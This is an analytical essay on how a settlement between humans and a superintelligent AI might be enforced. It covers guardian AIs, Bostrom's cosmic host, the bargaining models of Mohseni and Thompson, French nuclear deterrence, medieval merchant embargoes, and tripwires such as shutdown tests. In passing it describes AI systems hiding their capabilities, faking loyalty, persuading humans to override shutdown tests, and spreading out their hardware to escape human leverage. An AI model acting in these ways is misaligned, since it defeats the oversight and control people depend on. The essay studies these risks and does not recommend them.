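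The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something weaker, a powerful but limited general AI, or "AI nanny", that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the point at which AI would race far beyond human ability. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel 2012), he gives the nanny mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and acknowledges that it might prevent the Singularity for good. In the version on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the nanny draws on a global surveillance network, controls humanity's robots and has built-in inhibitions against modifying itself. *Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, adds that the nanny should reinterpret its goals when humans prompt it to, block any technology that would hinder it, and yield control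 to another AI at a set time.

The nanny would need to be only mildly superior to humans because nothing smarter than it would exist yet. It would enforce an agreement among humans not to build a superintelligence, rather than an agreement between humans and a superintelligence. If a hidden project built a superintelligence, the nanny might no longer outrank everyone, and its inhibitions would make it hard to catch up.

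Anything that outranked both humans and a superintelligence would have to be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton", or belong to one. *What Is Lock-In?* describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom introduced the term in *What Is a Singleton?* (2005), where he required that the agency be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could all meet this definition, so meeting it would not make an enforcer good.

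*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, asks how long an institution run by advanced AI could keep its aims fixed. Human institutions drift, partly because their founders die and successors read the founding documents differently. Computers can store many copies of a detailed statement of goals and correct errors by comparing them. They could also preserve AI minds that understand the goals, so the institution could consult the original understanding in new cases. Finnveden and his co-authors thought such an institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Their argument is about technical feasibility, and it assumes that the founders can give AI systems the intended goals.

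An institution of this kind could stay on guard for as long as a superintelligence kept its advantage, which none of Walter's guarantors had to do. It could also preserve a mistake in the terms for that long. Goertzel's nanny reduces that danger by listening to humans about what its goals mean, but an AI that could not beat the nanny might persuade enough humans to prompt it to reinterpret those goals.

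| Guardian | Who sets its aims | What would stop it from abusing its power | Is it a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Its programmers at first, then its own understanding of what they meant | Its own wish to stay Friendly | No, because the strongest AI is also the enforcer |
| AI nanny | Its builders, with some later prompting from humans | Built-in inhibitions and a date for handing over control | Between groups of humans, yes |
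| Singleton | Whoever founds or captures it | Its internal rules, if it has any | Only if neither party controls it |
| Locked-in institution | Its founders, possibly for good | Its founding rules | Only if both parties accept those rules and neither runs it |

Some of these guardians would replace the settlement instead of enforcing it. Under a Sysop, what humans kept would depend on the AI's goodwill, just as it would without a settlement. Both parties would need to help choose a neutral guardian's aims, and humans might have trouble detecting what a superintelligence had hidden in its part of the design.

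### Whether an enforcer only moves the problem

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from a bargaining model in which humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Humans stay as well off as they were before AI only if they have enough leverage, either because the AI needs what they supply or because they can hurt it, or if the AI cares enough about their welfare. Mohseni calls this degree of care alignment. To the objection that law could protect humans after they lose their leverage, he answers that binding institutions "move the alignment question to the enforcer", because a law that still binds is either enforced by another AI, whose care for humans then matters, or is a constraint inside the first AI, which is a form of alignment.

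He applies the same reasoning to people. If AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and what matters is how much they care about everyone else. The same doubt would apply to a committee that ran a guardian on humanity's behalf.

The problem need not be equally hard in its new place, and one of Mohseni's results helps to show why. Take an AI that needs nothing from humans and that they cannot hurt. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to human welfare as against its own goal. Humans stay as well off as before only if

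α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

where κ is how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources, x is the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before, and b is the welfare that this share gives them. In Mohseni's worked version b is about 0.63. If humans need a tenth of the resources, the required weight is 0.61 when κ is 10, 0.94 when it is 100 and 0.99 when it is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, as he warns, but the direction does not. The more an AI could do for itself with the humans' share, the more it has to care about them to leave it alone.

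A guardian that could overpower everyone could also take the humans' share, so the formula applies to it as well. If the guardian has an open-ended goal, it needs to be almost perfectly aligned, and humans have gained nothing by appointing it. But κ measures how much use an AI has for resources, not how strong it is. Even a very strong guardian would have little reason to take anything if it wanted only to keep certain terms in force and was satisfied once it had done so. Mohseni accepts that the required alignment stays bounded if an AI's goal can be satisfied.

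It is less clear whether guarding is such a goal. A guardian designed to minimize the chance of a breach can always use another sensor or energy reserve, and might end up taking over the humans' land to protect them better. Its builders would have to define how much protection is enough before they knew what the AI could do.

### Whether a narrow guardian is easier to align

A guardian can be narrow in its aims or its abilities. Narrow aims should make it easier to align, because it only has to recognise breaches, stop them and otherwise leave people alone, whereas a general AI in charge of the future has to choose well about everything.

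The guardian, however, would need abilities as broad as the AI's ways of cheating. An AI might break the terms by hacking, designing a pathogen, quietly buying up energy supplies or talking people out of their rights. The guardian would have to understand all of these about as well as the AI did. It would also have to judge whether somebody who sold land to the AI after a month of clever persuasion had really consented. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a similar doubt about Goertzel's plan. According to LessWrong, they held that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI.

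Some terms of a settlement take less judgement to enforce than others. A guardian can enforce a cap on a data centre's power use with a meter and a way to cut the supply, whereas enforcing a rule against manipulating voters requires a theory of what counts as manipulation. A guardian is therefore easier to align if the parties limit the settlement to facts that an instrument can check. But instruments can't measure the things humans would most want to protect, including their say over their own future.

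Humans would also have to test any candidate before they appointed it. In another of Mohseni's results, humans would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was, so every such AI, aligned or not, hides its ability, provided that hiding has little downside and such AIs are not too common. Mohseni adds that researchers can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. A candidate guardian would have a different incentive. Humans would want it to be both strong and loyal, so a disloyal candidate would have good reason to fake loyalty.

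Timing is also a problem. Mohseni argues that humans should build devices that commit AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. A guardian built that early would eventually face an AI that could outthink it. The guardian would then have to improve itself while keeping its aims intact through every improvement, or lose the superior strength it was built to have.

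### Powers beyond Earth

An enforcer that outranks any superintelligence built on Earth may already exist elsewhere. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft manuscript, argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or the operators of a simulation in which humans live, though nobody has observed a member of it. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because this could be true in several independent ways. The universe may be infinite, or large enough to contain many civilisations, and some physical theories imply that there are many universes.

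Bostrom asks whether humans should build a superintelligence that respects the host's norms, not whether the host would police a settlement on Earth. But he gives the example of two warring countries that both wish for an arbitrator powerful enough to make them stop, and suggests that members of the host might back a common norm for the same reason.

Bostrom describes how the host could have influence on Earth even if it cannot reach it. The host could control something elsewhere that an AI on Earth cares about, and decide what to do with it based on a prediction of how that AI behaves. An AI might also come within the host's reach later, if its expansion brought it into contact with an older civilisation. If we live in a simulation, its operators could intervene at any time, though they might have reasons not to.

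An AI that took these possibilities seriously would see the host as an enforcer with a small chance of inflicting an enormous loss. If complying is worth 60 to the AI and an unpunished breach is worth 1,000, as before, a 1 per cent chance of punishment would deter it if the punishment left it with minus 93,000. Other enforcers would lose influence as the AI grew more capable, but Bostrom thinks the host's influence would probably grow, because a superintelligence would be better at working out what the host's norms are and why it should respect them.

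This would protect humans only if the host wanted the settlement's terms kept. If an AI thought the host was as likely to punish it for keeping the terms as for breaking them, the threat of punishment would give it no reason to prefer either. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect the host to value cooperative AIs with modest appetites. He also suggests that it might dislike delays that make superintelligence less likely ever to exist. If its members were mostly AIs that had escaped their makers' intentions, and such AIs generally ended up with the same goal, it might even prefer that the next one escape too. The host would then be more an ally of the AI than a neutral third party.

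*What Can We Say About the Cosmic Host?* (2026) sets out five assumptions behind the idea, each depending on the ones before it. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some sense, some of them must be able to coordinate, they must have stable preferences about the whole cosmos, those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all five being true would be about 17 per cent. The essay also reports early tests of whether written principles could steer current language models towards the host's point of view. Results differed between model families, and the models tended to keep a human-centred outlook. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it gives no sign that AI systems converge on cosmic norms by themselves.

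Even a host that wanted to protect humans could do little to stop a breach. If it were a thousand light years away, it would learn of an attack a thousand years late, and its response would take at least another thousand years to arrive. It could not judge a dispute about what the terms meant. It would also struggle to give humans the confidence to sign, because they could not directly check whether the AI believed in the host, and an AI that did not would have a strong reason to claim that it did.

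## Making a breach costly without matching the stronger party

An enforcer strong enough to defeat a superintelligence may not exist, or may be as dangerous as the AI itself. But a weaker party that would lose any fight can still try to make a breach do the stronger party more harm than good. This is called cost imposition. France planned to do it to the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons, and medieval merchants did it to rulers by refusing to trade. Two recent models address whether humans could do it to a superintelligent AI.

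### France and the Soviet Union

In the 1950s France depended on an American promise to answer a Soviet attack. Charles de Gaulle, who became president in 1959, thought that promise had lost much of its credibility once the superpowers were evenly matched in nuclear weapons. He concluded that France needed its own small nuclear force, as Fried recounts in *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*.

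France could not match the Soviet arsenal, but General Pierre Gallois, one of four officers who worked out France's nuclear doctrine, argued that it did not need to. His idea became known as *dissuasion du faible au fort*, or deterrence of the strong by the weak. France would target the enemy's population and economic centres, so it would not need enough missiles to destroy the enemy's forces. De Gaulle reportedly said that nobody lightly attacks people who can kill 80 million Russians, even if the attacker could kill ten times as many French people.

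In 1963 de Gaulle said that "deterrence is proportional to the stake". Conquering France would have brought the Soviet Union a limited gain, so France only had to threaten damage greater than that gain.

A small force has to survive a first strike and get through the enemy's defences. France has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol since the 1970s, so that an attacker who destroyed every French airfield would still face retaliation. It has adjusted its arsenal as other countries' defences improved, under a principle called strict sufficiency, which means having only enough force to cause damage an aggressor would find unacceptable.

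French leaders have since partly moved away from this language. The government dropped Gallois's phrase from its public statements in 1994, according to IRSEM's *Articles et documents sur la dissuasion nucléaire* (2025). In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in warheads since 1992 and spoke of strikes from which a target would not recover. JIIA's *“Forward Deterrence” and the New Age of France’s Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese research institute, contrasts this wording with the older idea of damage that outweighs any gain. Fried sees the change as an evolution of the doctrine and notes that Macron did not mention strict sufficiency.

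The Soviet Union never attacked France, but France belonged to NATO throughout the Cold War, so we cannot tell how much its own force contributed to deterring an attack. The doctrine would also be harder to apply to an AI. Soviet leaders had cities to lose, and French planners knew where they were. Humans would have to find out what an AI valued, perhaps its data centres or power supplies. They would also have to hide their means of damaging those things from an AI much better at finding them than humans are at hiding them.

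### Merchants who refused to trade

A weak party can also withhold something that the strong party wants. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, used this idea to explain why medieval rulers kept their promises to foreign merchants. A ruler strong enough to protect the merchants was also strong enough to rob them, and he was tempted to once they had brought their goods to his town. The merchants could seldom fight back, because fortifications made defence easier than attack until the fifteenth century and sending an army to a distant port was expensive (Greif 2006, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*).

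One merchant's refusal to return was a weak threat. Suppose, for illustration, that trade in a town is worth 1,000 a year. The ruler collects 100 in tax and spends 60 on protecting a hundred merchants, which leaves him 40. If he stops protecting one of them, he saves 0.6. When the town has about as many merchants as it can usefully hold, losing one hardly changes the value of trade, so the ruler comes out ahead. But if all hundred stay away, he loses his whole income from trade. The most he can get by cheating is 100 in a single year, while keeping his word gets him 40 every year. He does better to keep it as long as he values next year's income at 60 per cent or more of this year's.

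Greif and his co-authors argue that merchant guilds made the threat of a collective boycott effective. Around 1050, when the ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish traders double the usual tariff, they sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and he gave way within a year. Genoa fared worse with Tabriz, on the route to Persia and China. After the ruler there seized Genoese goods in 1340, Genoa banned trade with the city, and in 1344 he promised compensation. When the merchants returned, they were met with robbery and murder. A later ruler invited the Italians back but could not give them the guarantees they wanted.

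An embargo also gives merchants a reason to break it. As trade shrinks, each remaining merchant becomes more valuable to the ruler, who can offer him generous terms and has good reason to honour them. When German towns stopped selling food to Norway in 1284, they posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers and expelled the merchants of Bremen, who had refused to join, from all their trading stations abroad. Norway suffered a famine and made amends.

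In Bruges, German merchants won lasting terms only after their towns could discipline one another. Most of the foreign merchants there, including the Germans, moved their trade to another town in 1280 and returned two years later with a new agreement. The city then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose local association could not control merchants outside Bruges. By 1307 the German towns could discipline one another. They imposed an embargo without the other foreign merchants, and Bruges kept the resulting terms for decades. During another embargo in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne turned them down.

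Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) dispute this account in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*. They show that a boycott can hold without any power to punish members, provided the guild limits its membership and demands compensation for the injured before trade resumes. They also show that the failure of one merchant's boycott depends on an assumption about how much a ruler saves by cheating him. Under another plausible assumption, separate boycotts work as well as a joint one. They mention a rival theory from Roberta Dessí and Sheilagh Ogilvie, in which guilds colluded with rulers to restrict trade at everyone else's expense. If that happened often, a group of humans who controlled something an AI needed might likewise make a private deal with it.

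The guilds had two advantages that humans might lack against a superintelligent AI. Their members' homes were outside the ruler's territory, so he could not simply follow them and take what they withheld. The rulers also wanted the trade. An embargo on a ruler who had no use for foreign wool or grain would have hurt only the merchants.

### Thompson's three models

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that self-interest could restrain a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans. In his example, an AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. He first assumes that humans can still punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step.

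In the sanctions game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans can accept the loss or spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI, perhaps with a fine, a cap on its electricity or computing power, or the loss of its internet access. The AI gets most from an unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from a punished theft. Because humans decide after the theft, when punishment can no longer prevent it, they will punish only if they would lose less by punishing than by leaving the theft alone. Suppose they would lose 50 by leaving it alone. If they would lose 20 by punishing, they will punish, and an AI that foresees this will trade. If they would lose 80 by punishing, they will do nothing, and the AI will steal.

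A sanction can therefore be severe enough to deter and still fail, because the AI doesn't expect humans to use it. Thompson accepts that humans would tolerate some harm, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources. But if humans would lose 20 by punishing the AI, it could steal 10 at a time and get away with each theft, and after ten thefts they would have lost 100. To prevent this, humans would have to treat the whole series as one breach.

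Next Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish. He considers what would happen if humans could flee to rival AIs, and then takes that option away too. In this second model a single AI rules over people who cannot leave. It borrows from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of autocrats, in which a ruler who expects to stay in power has a stake in his subjects' output. If he takes everything this year, they will produce little next year. The AI compares taking everything once with taxing humans every year, and it chooses the tax if

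δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

where S is what it gets from taking everything, T is the yearly tax, s is what it can take in each later year after it has robbed them, and δ is how much it values next year's income relative to this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI will tax as long as δ is at least two-thirds.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can be backed up on computers and need not die. He warns that building short-sighted AIs in the hope that they will seek less power could make theft more attractive to those AIs. He also thinks an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax or a promise of due process, because people produce more when they are secure.

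Humans might not like this arrangement, since the AI does not compensate them for what it takes. Thompson says enslavement fits the same model, with an owner who feeds and educates workers and gives them medical care because that raises their output. He claims that a patient AI would not take everything.

In the third model, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans and no interest in their later output. Thompson adapts a model by the economist Peter Leeson of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. Humans first choose whether to produce a large surplus or only enough to live on. If they produce a surplus, the AI will steal it. Otherwise, there is so little to take that the AI would do better to spend its effort elsewhere. The AI can then ignore humans or pay in advance for zinc they have not yet mined. Suppose zinc bought for immediate delivery would be worth 60 to the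 AI and ignoring humans is worth 30. The AI will pay in advance if it values goods delivered later at half or more of their value today.

This reverses the usual commitment problem, because the AI, which nobody can force to pay, pays first and humans then owe the goods. Humans deliver because the AI would otherwise take whatever they had. They can also credibly threaten to produce nothing extra without payment, since they would lose any surplus anyway. However, Thompson's game ends when humans deliver the zinc, so it leaves out the possibility that the AI then takes its payment back. Humans would be safer if the AI paid with something they could use up at once, such as medical treatment, than with gold.

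Thompson concludes that complete confiscation would happen only if humans could not punish the AI, they had nowhere to flee, and the AI was short-sighted. He thinks this makes a catastrophe less likely than most writers on AI safety suppose. His evidence is a set of formal models, supported by comparisons with human rulers and bandits, and includes no observations of actual AI systems.

### Mohseni's condition

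Mohseni uses a stricter test than Thompson does, requiring that humans stay as well off as they were before AI. His model gives the amount of leverage this takes when the AI does not care about them.

Humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, which counts as one unit. As before, κ is what the AI can produce with each unit, but it can now produce that much only if humans cooperate and receive enough to keep their labour and institutions going. Without humans it can produce only a fraction θ of κ, so 1 − θ measures its dependence on them. If bargaining fails, humans can also destroy some of its output, and γ is the loss they can cause as a fraction of κ.

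If the AI gives humans a share x, it produces κ(1 − x). If the two sides fail to agree, it produces κθ and loses κγ. It prefers the agreement only when 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, so the largest share it would ever concede is just under 1 − θ + γ. If x_h is the share that humans need to be as well off as before, they can get it only if

x_h < (1 − θ) + γ

In words, the AI's dependence on humans plus the cost they can impose must exceed the share they need.

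That share depends on how much humans can do with resources. Mohseni measures this by s, which is 1 before AI and rises as AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In the version he uses for calculations, human welfare depends on s multiplied by the share. Before AI, humans had all resources and s was 1, so afterwards they need a share of 1/s to be as well off as before. If s is 10, they need a tenth of all resources.

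Suppose s is 10 and the AI could produce 95 per cent as much without humans. Its dependence on humans contributes 0.05 of the 0.1 they need, so they must also be able to destroy more than another 5 per cent of its full output. For a fully independent AI, θ is 1 and dependence contributes nothing. Humans must then be able to impose a loss greater than 1/s of the AI's full output, or κ/s in absolute terms.

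| AI capability (κ) | Productivity of resources in human hands (s) | Share humans need | Cost they must be able to exceed (κ/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% | 10 |

Humans who could impose a loss of 20 on the AI would have enough leverage in the first case. If the AI became ten times as capable and humans gained nothing from it, the same threat would be far too small. If humans also became ten times as productive with their resources, the threat would be enough again, because they would need a much smaller share.

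Mohseni assumes that human leverage will shrink but does not derive it. In the first two rows, humans must be able to destroy a tenth of the AI's output, however capable it is. If they could always cut the power to a fifth of its data centres, their threat would grow along with the AI. They would lose leverage if the AI hid its machines, spread them out or learned to repair them faster than humans could damage them. A superintelligence would have good reason to do all of this, since an AI that needs nothing from humans would be better off without their threat.

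Enough leverage also doesn't guarantee humans a good bargain. It means only that the AI would accept some division that leaves them as well off as before. An AI with the stronger bargaining position can offer them much less, down to what they would get if talks failed or what it must give them to keep them working, whichever is higher. In Mohseni's illustration, an AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining, while humans have no way to harm it. An acceptable division exists until the AI could produce about two-thirds of its output alone, but humans fall below their old standard of living when it could produce about a third.

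Mohseni also finds a version of the merchants' problem. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal, however much the AI depends on the input. The suppliers keep their leverage only if they act together.

### Whether AI will keep wanting what humans produce

Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they apply different standards. An AI that taxed humans heavily but left them enough to keep working would fit Thompson's prediction but fail Mohseni's test. Mohseni's own model produces almost this outcome when a strong AI still needs human labour.

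Thompson and Mohseni mainly disagree about whether a superintelligence would go on wanting what humans produce. Thompson assumes it would. Like Salib and Goldstein, he relies on comparative advantage, with the AI leaving zinc to humans while it works on interstellar engineering. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage makes the AI somewhat dependent on humans, but not enough. If human work adds 2 per cent to the AI's output and humans need a tenth of all resources, the AI gives up far more than it gains by keeping them at their old standard of living.

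The difference comes from one term in Thompson's tax model. He assumes that the AI will earn little after robbing humans, because little will be left to take. But if it could put its own machines on their land and earn 50 a year, against 40 from taxing them, it would do better to take everything now, however patient it was. The credit model has the same weakness. Humans can refuse to mine zinc, but that wouldn't stop an AI from taking their land, sunlight and minerals, and an AI that wants those doesn't need to wait for human output.

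Much depends on what limits the number of AIs. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, argues that humans could keep well-paid jobs because the supply of AI will be limited. He makes an exception for a world where people can turn energy directly into more computing, since it could then be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. Mohseni compares humans to horses and mules, whose owners fed and housed them because they needed their work. Most American horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

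Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, and that if it caused harm as a side effect, such as pollution, humans might pay it to stop. A payment works only if humans have something the AI wants and cannot easily take. Mohseni agrees that humans lose nothing if the AI can get all it wants without touching what they have, but he doubts this would hold for an AI with open-ended goals, which could always use more land and energy.

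Neither model can show how dependent a superintelligence would be on humans. Mohseni recommends tracking, as AI develops, how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems use still requires humans. This would also show whether humans could still threaten to withhold work the AI needed, as the merchants withheld their goods, or could only threaten to damage the AI.

### Threats that would ruin both sides

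Ellsberg's doubt about threats that are harmful to carry out is strongest when doing so would ruin whoever made them. The Maghribi traders lost little by their embargo because they could take their goods to Tunisia. Humans might be able to hurt a superintelligence only by shutting down power grids and data centres that also ran their own hospitals, banks and food deliveries. In Thompson's sanctions game, this is a punishment that hurts the punisher more than the theft does.

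Suppose a settlement gives humans 50, and carrying out their threat to retaliate would leave them with 5. If the AI breaks the terms and cuts their share to 30, retaliating would lose them another 25, so they will probably accept the cut. The AI could then reduce their share to 20, and later to 10, and retaliating would still leave them worse off. If humans always chose what was best for them at the time, the threat would protect only the last 5.

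France faces a similar problem, because a president who launched missiles at a much stronger nuclear power could expect France to be destroyed in return. The American research group FAS describes French deterrence as resting on technical, human and political credibility, and only the technical part concerns weapons. The president alone can order a launch, so allies cannot veto it. France also keeps its definition of "vital interests" vague, so that an enemy can't tell how far it can safely go, and it reserves the right to fire a single nuclear warning before anything larger. Fried points out that these methods work less well for protecting other countries. Macron wants French weapons to help protect Europe but refuses any binding promise to use them. Poland and the Baltic states have no firmer guarantee than before, and they have reason to doubt France much as de Gaulle doubted the United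 States.

A threat can deter even if it might not be carried out. Suppose the AI has 50 under the settlement, would have 70 after taking 20 from humans, and would have minus 430 if they retaliated. By the deterrence condition, a 4 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter it. Human leaders deciding whether to retaliate might be angry, frightened or mistaken, so their rivals have usually been unable to rule out a chance of that size. A superintelligence that could predict those leaders accurately might be able to rule it out.

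## Tripwires that bring in a stronger response

Human leaders' threat to retaliate would not deter a superintelligence that could tell they would back down. One remedy is to take the decision away from the leaders in advance. With a tripwire, a breach automatically triggers a response stronger than the tripwire itself could mount. Military strategists use the word for a small garrison whose loss would draw a great power into a war, and AI safety researchers use it for a test or threshold that leads to a shutdown or a pause.

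### Garrisons in Berlin and Zimbabwe

The military idea of a tripwire owes most to Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), and its best-known example is West Berlin, a Western enclave inside Communist East Germany during the Cold War. The Western allies kept about 12,000 soldiers there, about 7,000 of them American, which was far too few to stop the Soviet army. Schelling asked what they could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought the United States would have to respond to such a loss, so Soviet leaders had to expect that an attack would lead to a much larger war.

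A garrison was supposed to bind a president more tightly than a treaty could. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast point out that the United States deliberately wrote loopholes into its alliances after 1945. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, lets each member decide how much help to give. The strategist Glenn Snyder observed in 1961 that the garrison was there to involve the nuclear powers, not to show that a Soviet attack had begun, which would be obvious without it.

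Walter applies the term "tripwire" to Britain's role in ending Zimbabwe's civil war in 1979. She contrasts this with Lebanon, where Syria had enough soldiers to deter an attack without reinforcements. The British-led Commonwealth force had well under 2,000 soldiers to watch over camps where many times that number of guerrillas had gathered with their weapons. It could not have defeated them, so any protection it gave came from the expectation that Britain would react to an attack. The settlement lasted, but the party that most of the guerrillas supported won the election that followed, so it had little reason to return to war whatever Britain might have done.

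### Tests and thresholds for AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a tripwire as a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on an AI, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down if the tests show signs of danger. For example, a laboratory might give an AI what looks like a working internet connection, which it is not allowed to use, and cut its power as soon as it tries. Bostrom thought tripwires were most useful during an AI's development, and worried that a full superintelligence would find ways to avoid detection.

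An if–then commitment is a looser arrangement. A developer promises to add specific safeguards if one of its models shows a particular dangerous ability, and to pause if it cannot add them. The ability might be guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and the safeguard might be security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model.

All of these arrangements have a detector, a link that is supposed to be hard to cut, and a stronger response behind it.

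| | Detector | Link | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin garrison | Soldiers in the path of an attack | The cost to a president of ignoring their deaths | American forces, including nuclear weapons |
| Zimbabwe force | Soldiers at the guerrillas' camps | Britain's public commitment | British intervention |
| Shutdown test | Diagnostic tests on the AI | A switch that needs no human decision | Loss of power or computing |
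| If–then commitment | Tests of dangerous abilities | The developer's promise, or a law | New safeguards or a pause |

In Berlin an attack would have been easy to detect, and deterrence depended on whether it would bring a stronger response. With AI, detection may be the harder part, because a system can gain an ability without anyone noticing. An if–then commitment may also fail to produce the promised pause. Unless a law requires the pause, the company that made the commitment can rewrite it, and it will be most tempted to do so when pausing would let a rival overtake it.

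Automation makes the link between a tripwire and its response harder to cut. The Soviet Union deployed an automated system for launching nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the less such a system depends on a human decision, the less an attacker can hope that someone will hesitate to launch. But automation also removes the chance for a person to catch a mistake. A shutdown test that ran daily and gave a false alarm once in a thousand runs would switch off a harmless AI about every three years. If the AI were running hospitals or power grids, people would soon demand a way to override the test, and an AI good at persuasion could then try to get them to use it.

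### Whether small garrisons restrain attackers

Reiter and Poast argue that tripwire forces add little to deterrence because a government may decide not to avenge its dead soldiers, and because an attacker may expect to seize its target before help arrives. Such a seizure, known as a fait accompli, can also leave the attacker in a better defensive position, which makes it harder to reverse.

American history gives some support to the first reason. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a wider war, and the United States eventually withdrew. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and navy recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

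Archival evidence has also weakened the Berlin example. Reiter and Poast report that neither Stalin in 1948 nor Khrushchev in the following years meant to invade West Berlin. East German and Soviet officials discussed the flow of refugees, recognition of East Germany and closing the border, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. The garrison therefore had no planned attack to deter. A defender of Schelling could reply that officials seldom discuss an option they have already ruled out, and that the garrison may be why they ruled it out. The documents cannot show whether the garrison had this effect.

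In Korea the records show more of the attackers' reasoning. In March 1949 the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South, and Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, a force that American officials called a tripwire. In April 1950 Kim promised victory within days, and Stalin approved the attack, saying that the Americans should not have time "to come to their senses".

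The United States did intervene on a large scale, but the prospect of this response did not deter Stalin because he expected it to come too late. Reiter and Poast do not claim that withdrawing the troops was enough to cause the war. Other things changed between the two decisions, including the first Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the garrison. Some historians have also thought that Stalin doubted American willingness to fight after a January 1950 speech in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence line. But Reiter and Poast cite internal Soviet and Chinese documents that describe the speech as a smokescreen.

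Their remaining case, Belgium in 1914, had no British garrison. They argue that a large one would have deterred Germany, whose war plan needed a rapid march through Belgium. General Schlieffen, who devised the plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would be very difficult if the English army were present. This evidence concerns large forces, not tripwires.

In these cases, small garrisons clearly failed once, in Korea, and their successes in Berlin and Zimbabwe are doubtful. People also use "tripwire" for very different forces. Reiter and Poast call a force a tripwire only if it is too small to shift the local balance. Pew Research Center counted about 23,400 American troops in South Korea in March 2026 and noted that people often describe them as a tripwire. That is more than the force that made Stalin hesitate in 1949, though both Korean armies have grown since then.

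By contrast, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, predicts that even a small force commits the defender to respond, because of a nationalism that it claims exists in every state. Even if this is true, it might not have saved South Korea from invasion in 1950, when the Americans honoured their commitment after the attack had begun.

### Public support and allies' confidence

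Other researchers have studied the link directly by asking whether the public would support a response. *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), by the political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward, describes an online experiment with 1,200 participants. Each participant read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios, including how many American troops were in the victim's territory. The figures below show how much each feature changed support for American intervention.

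| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops present | No troops | About +3 points |
| Tens of thousands of troops present | No troops | About +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 points |
| Intervention has about even odds | Almost certain success | About −6 points |
| Intervention will probably fail | Almost certain success | About −15 points |
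| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 points |

The troops in these scenarios were close to the fighting, but nobody had attacked them, so the experiment did not test Schelling's claim about dead soldiers. Musgrave and Ward later tested it in two more experiments. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), a working paper, found that hypothetical attacks on American troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly, and that a desire for revenge explained the increase better than concern for reputation. The published article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concludes that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts assume.

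These experiments measured what Americans say about hypothetical wars, not whether a president would act. A president can act without much public support or persuade the public to give it. The experiments also did not measure what an attacker believes, and a garrison could deter an attacker who wrongly thought the public would insist on revenge.

Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg study allies' confidence in their article "Trivial Tripwires?", using surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. According to *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a commentary on the article, they treat reassurance as a product of both resolve and capability, so some deployments reassure more than others. A tripwire force shows resolve but has little capability of its own. Confidence matters to a settlement because the weaker party has to sign it, but an ally's confidence may not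 match how well it is protected.

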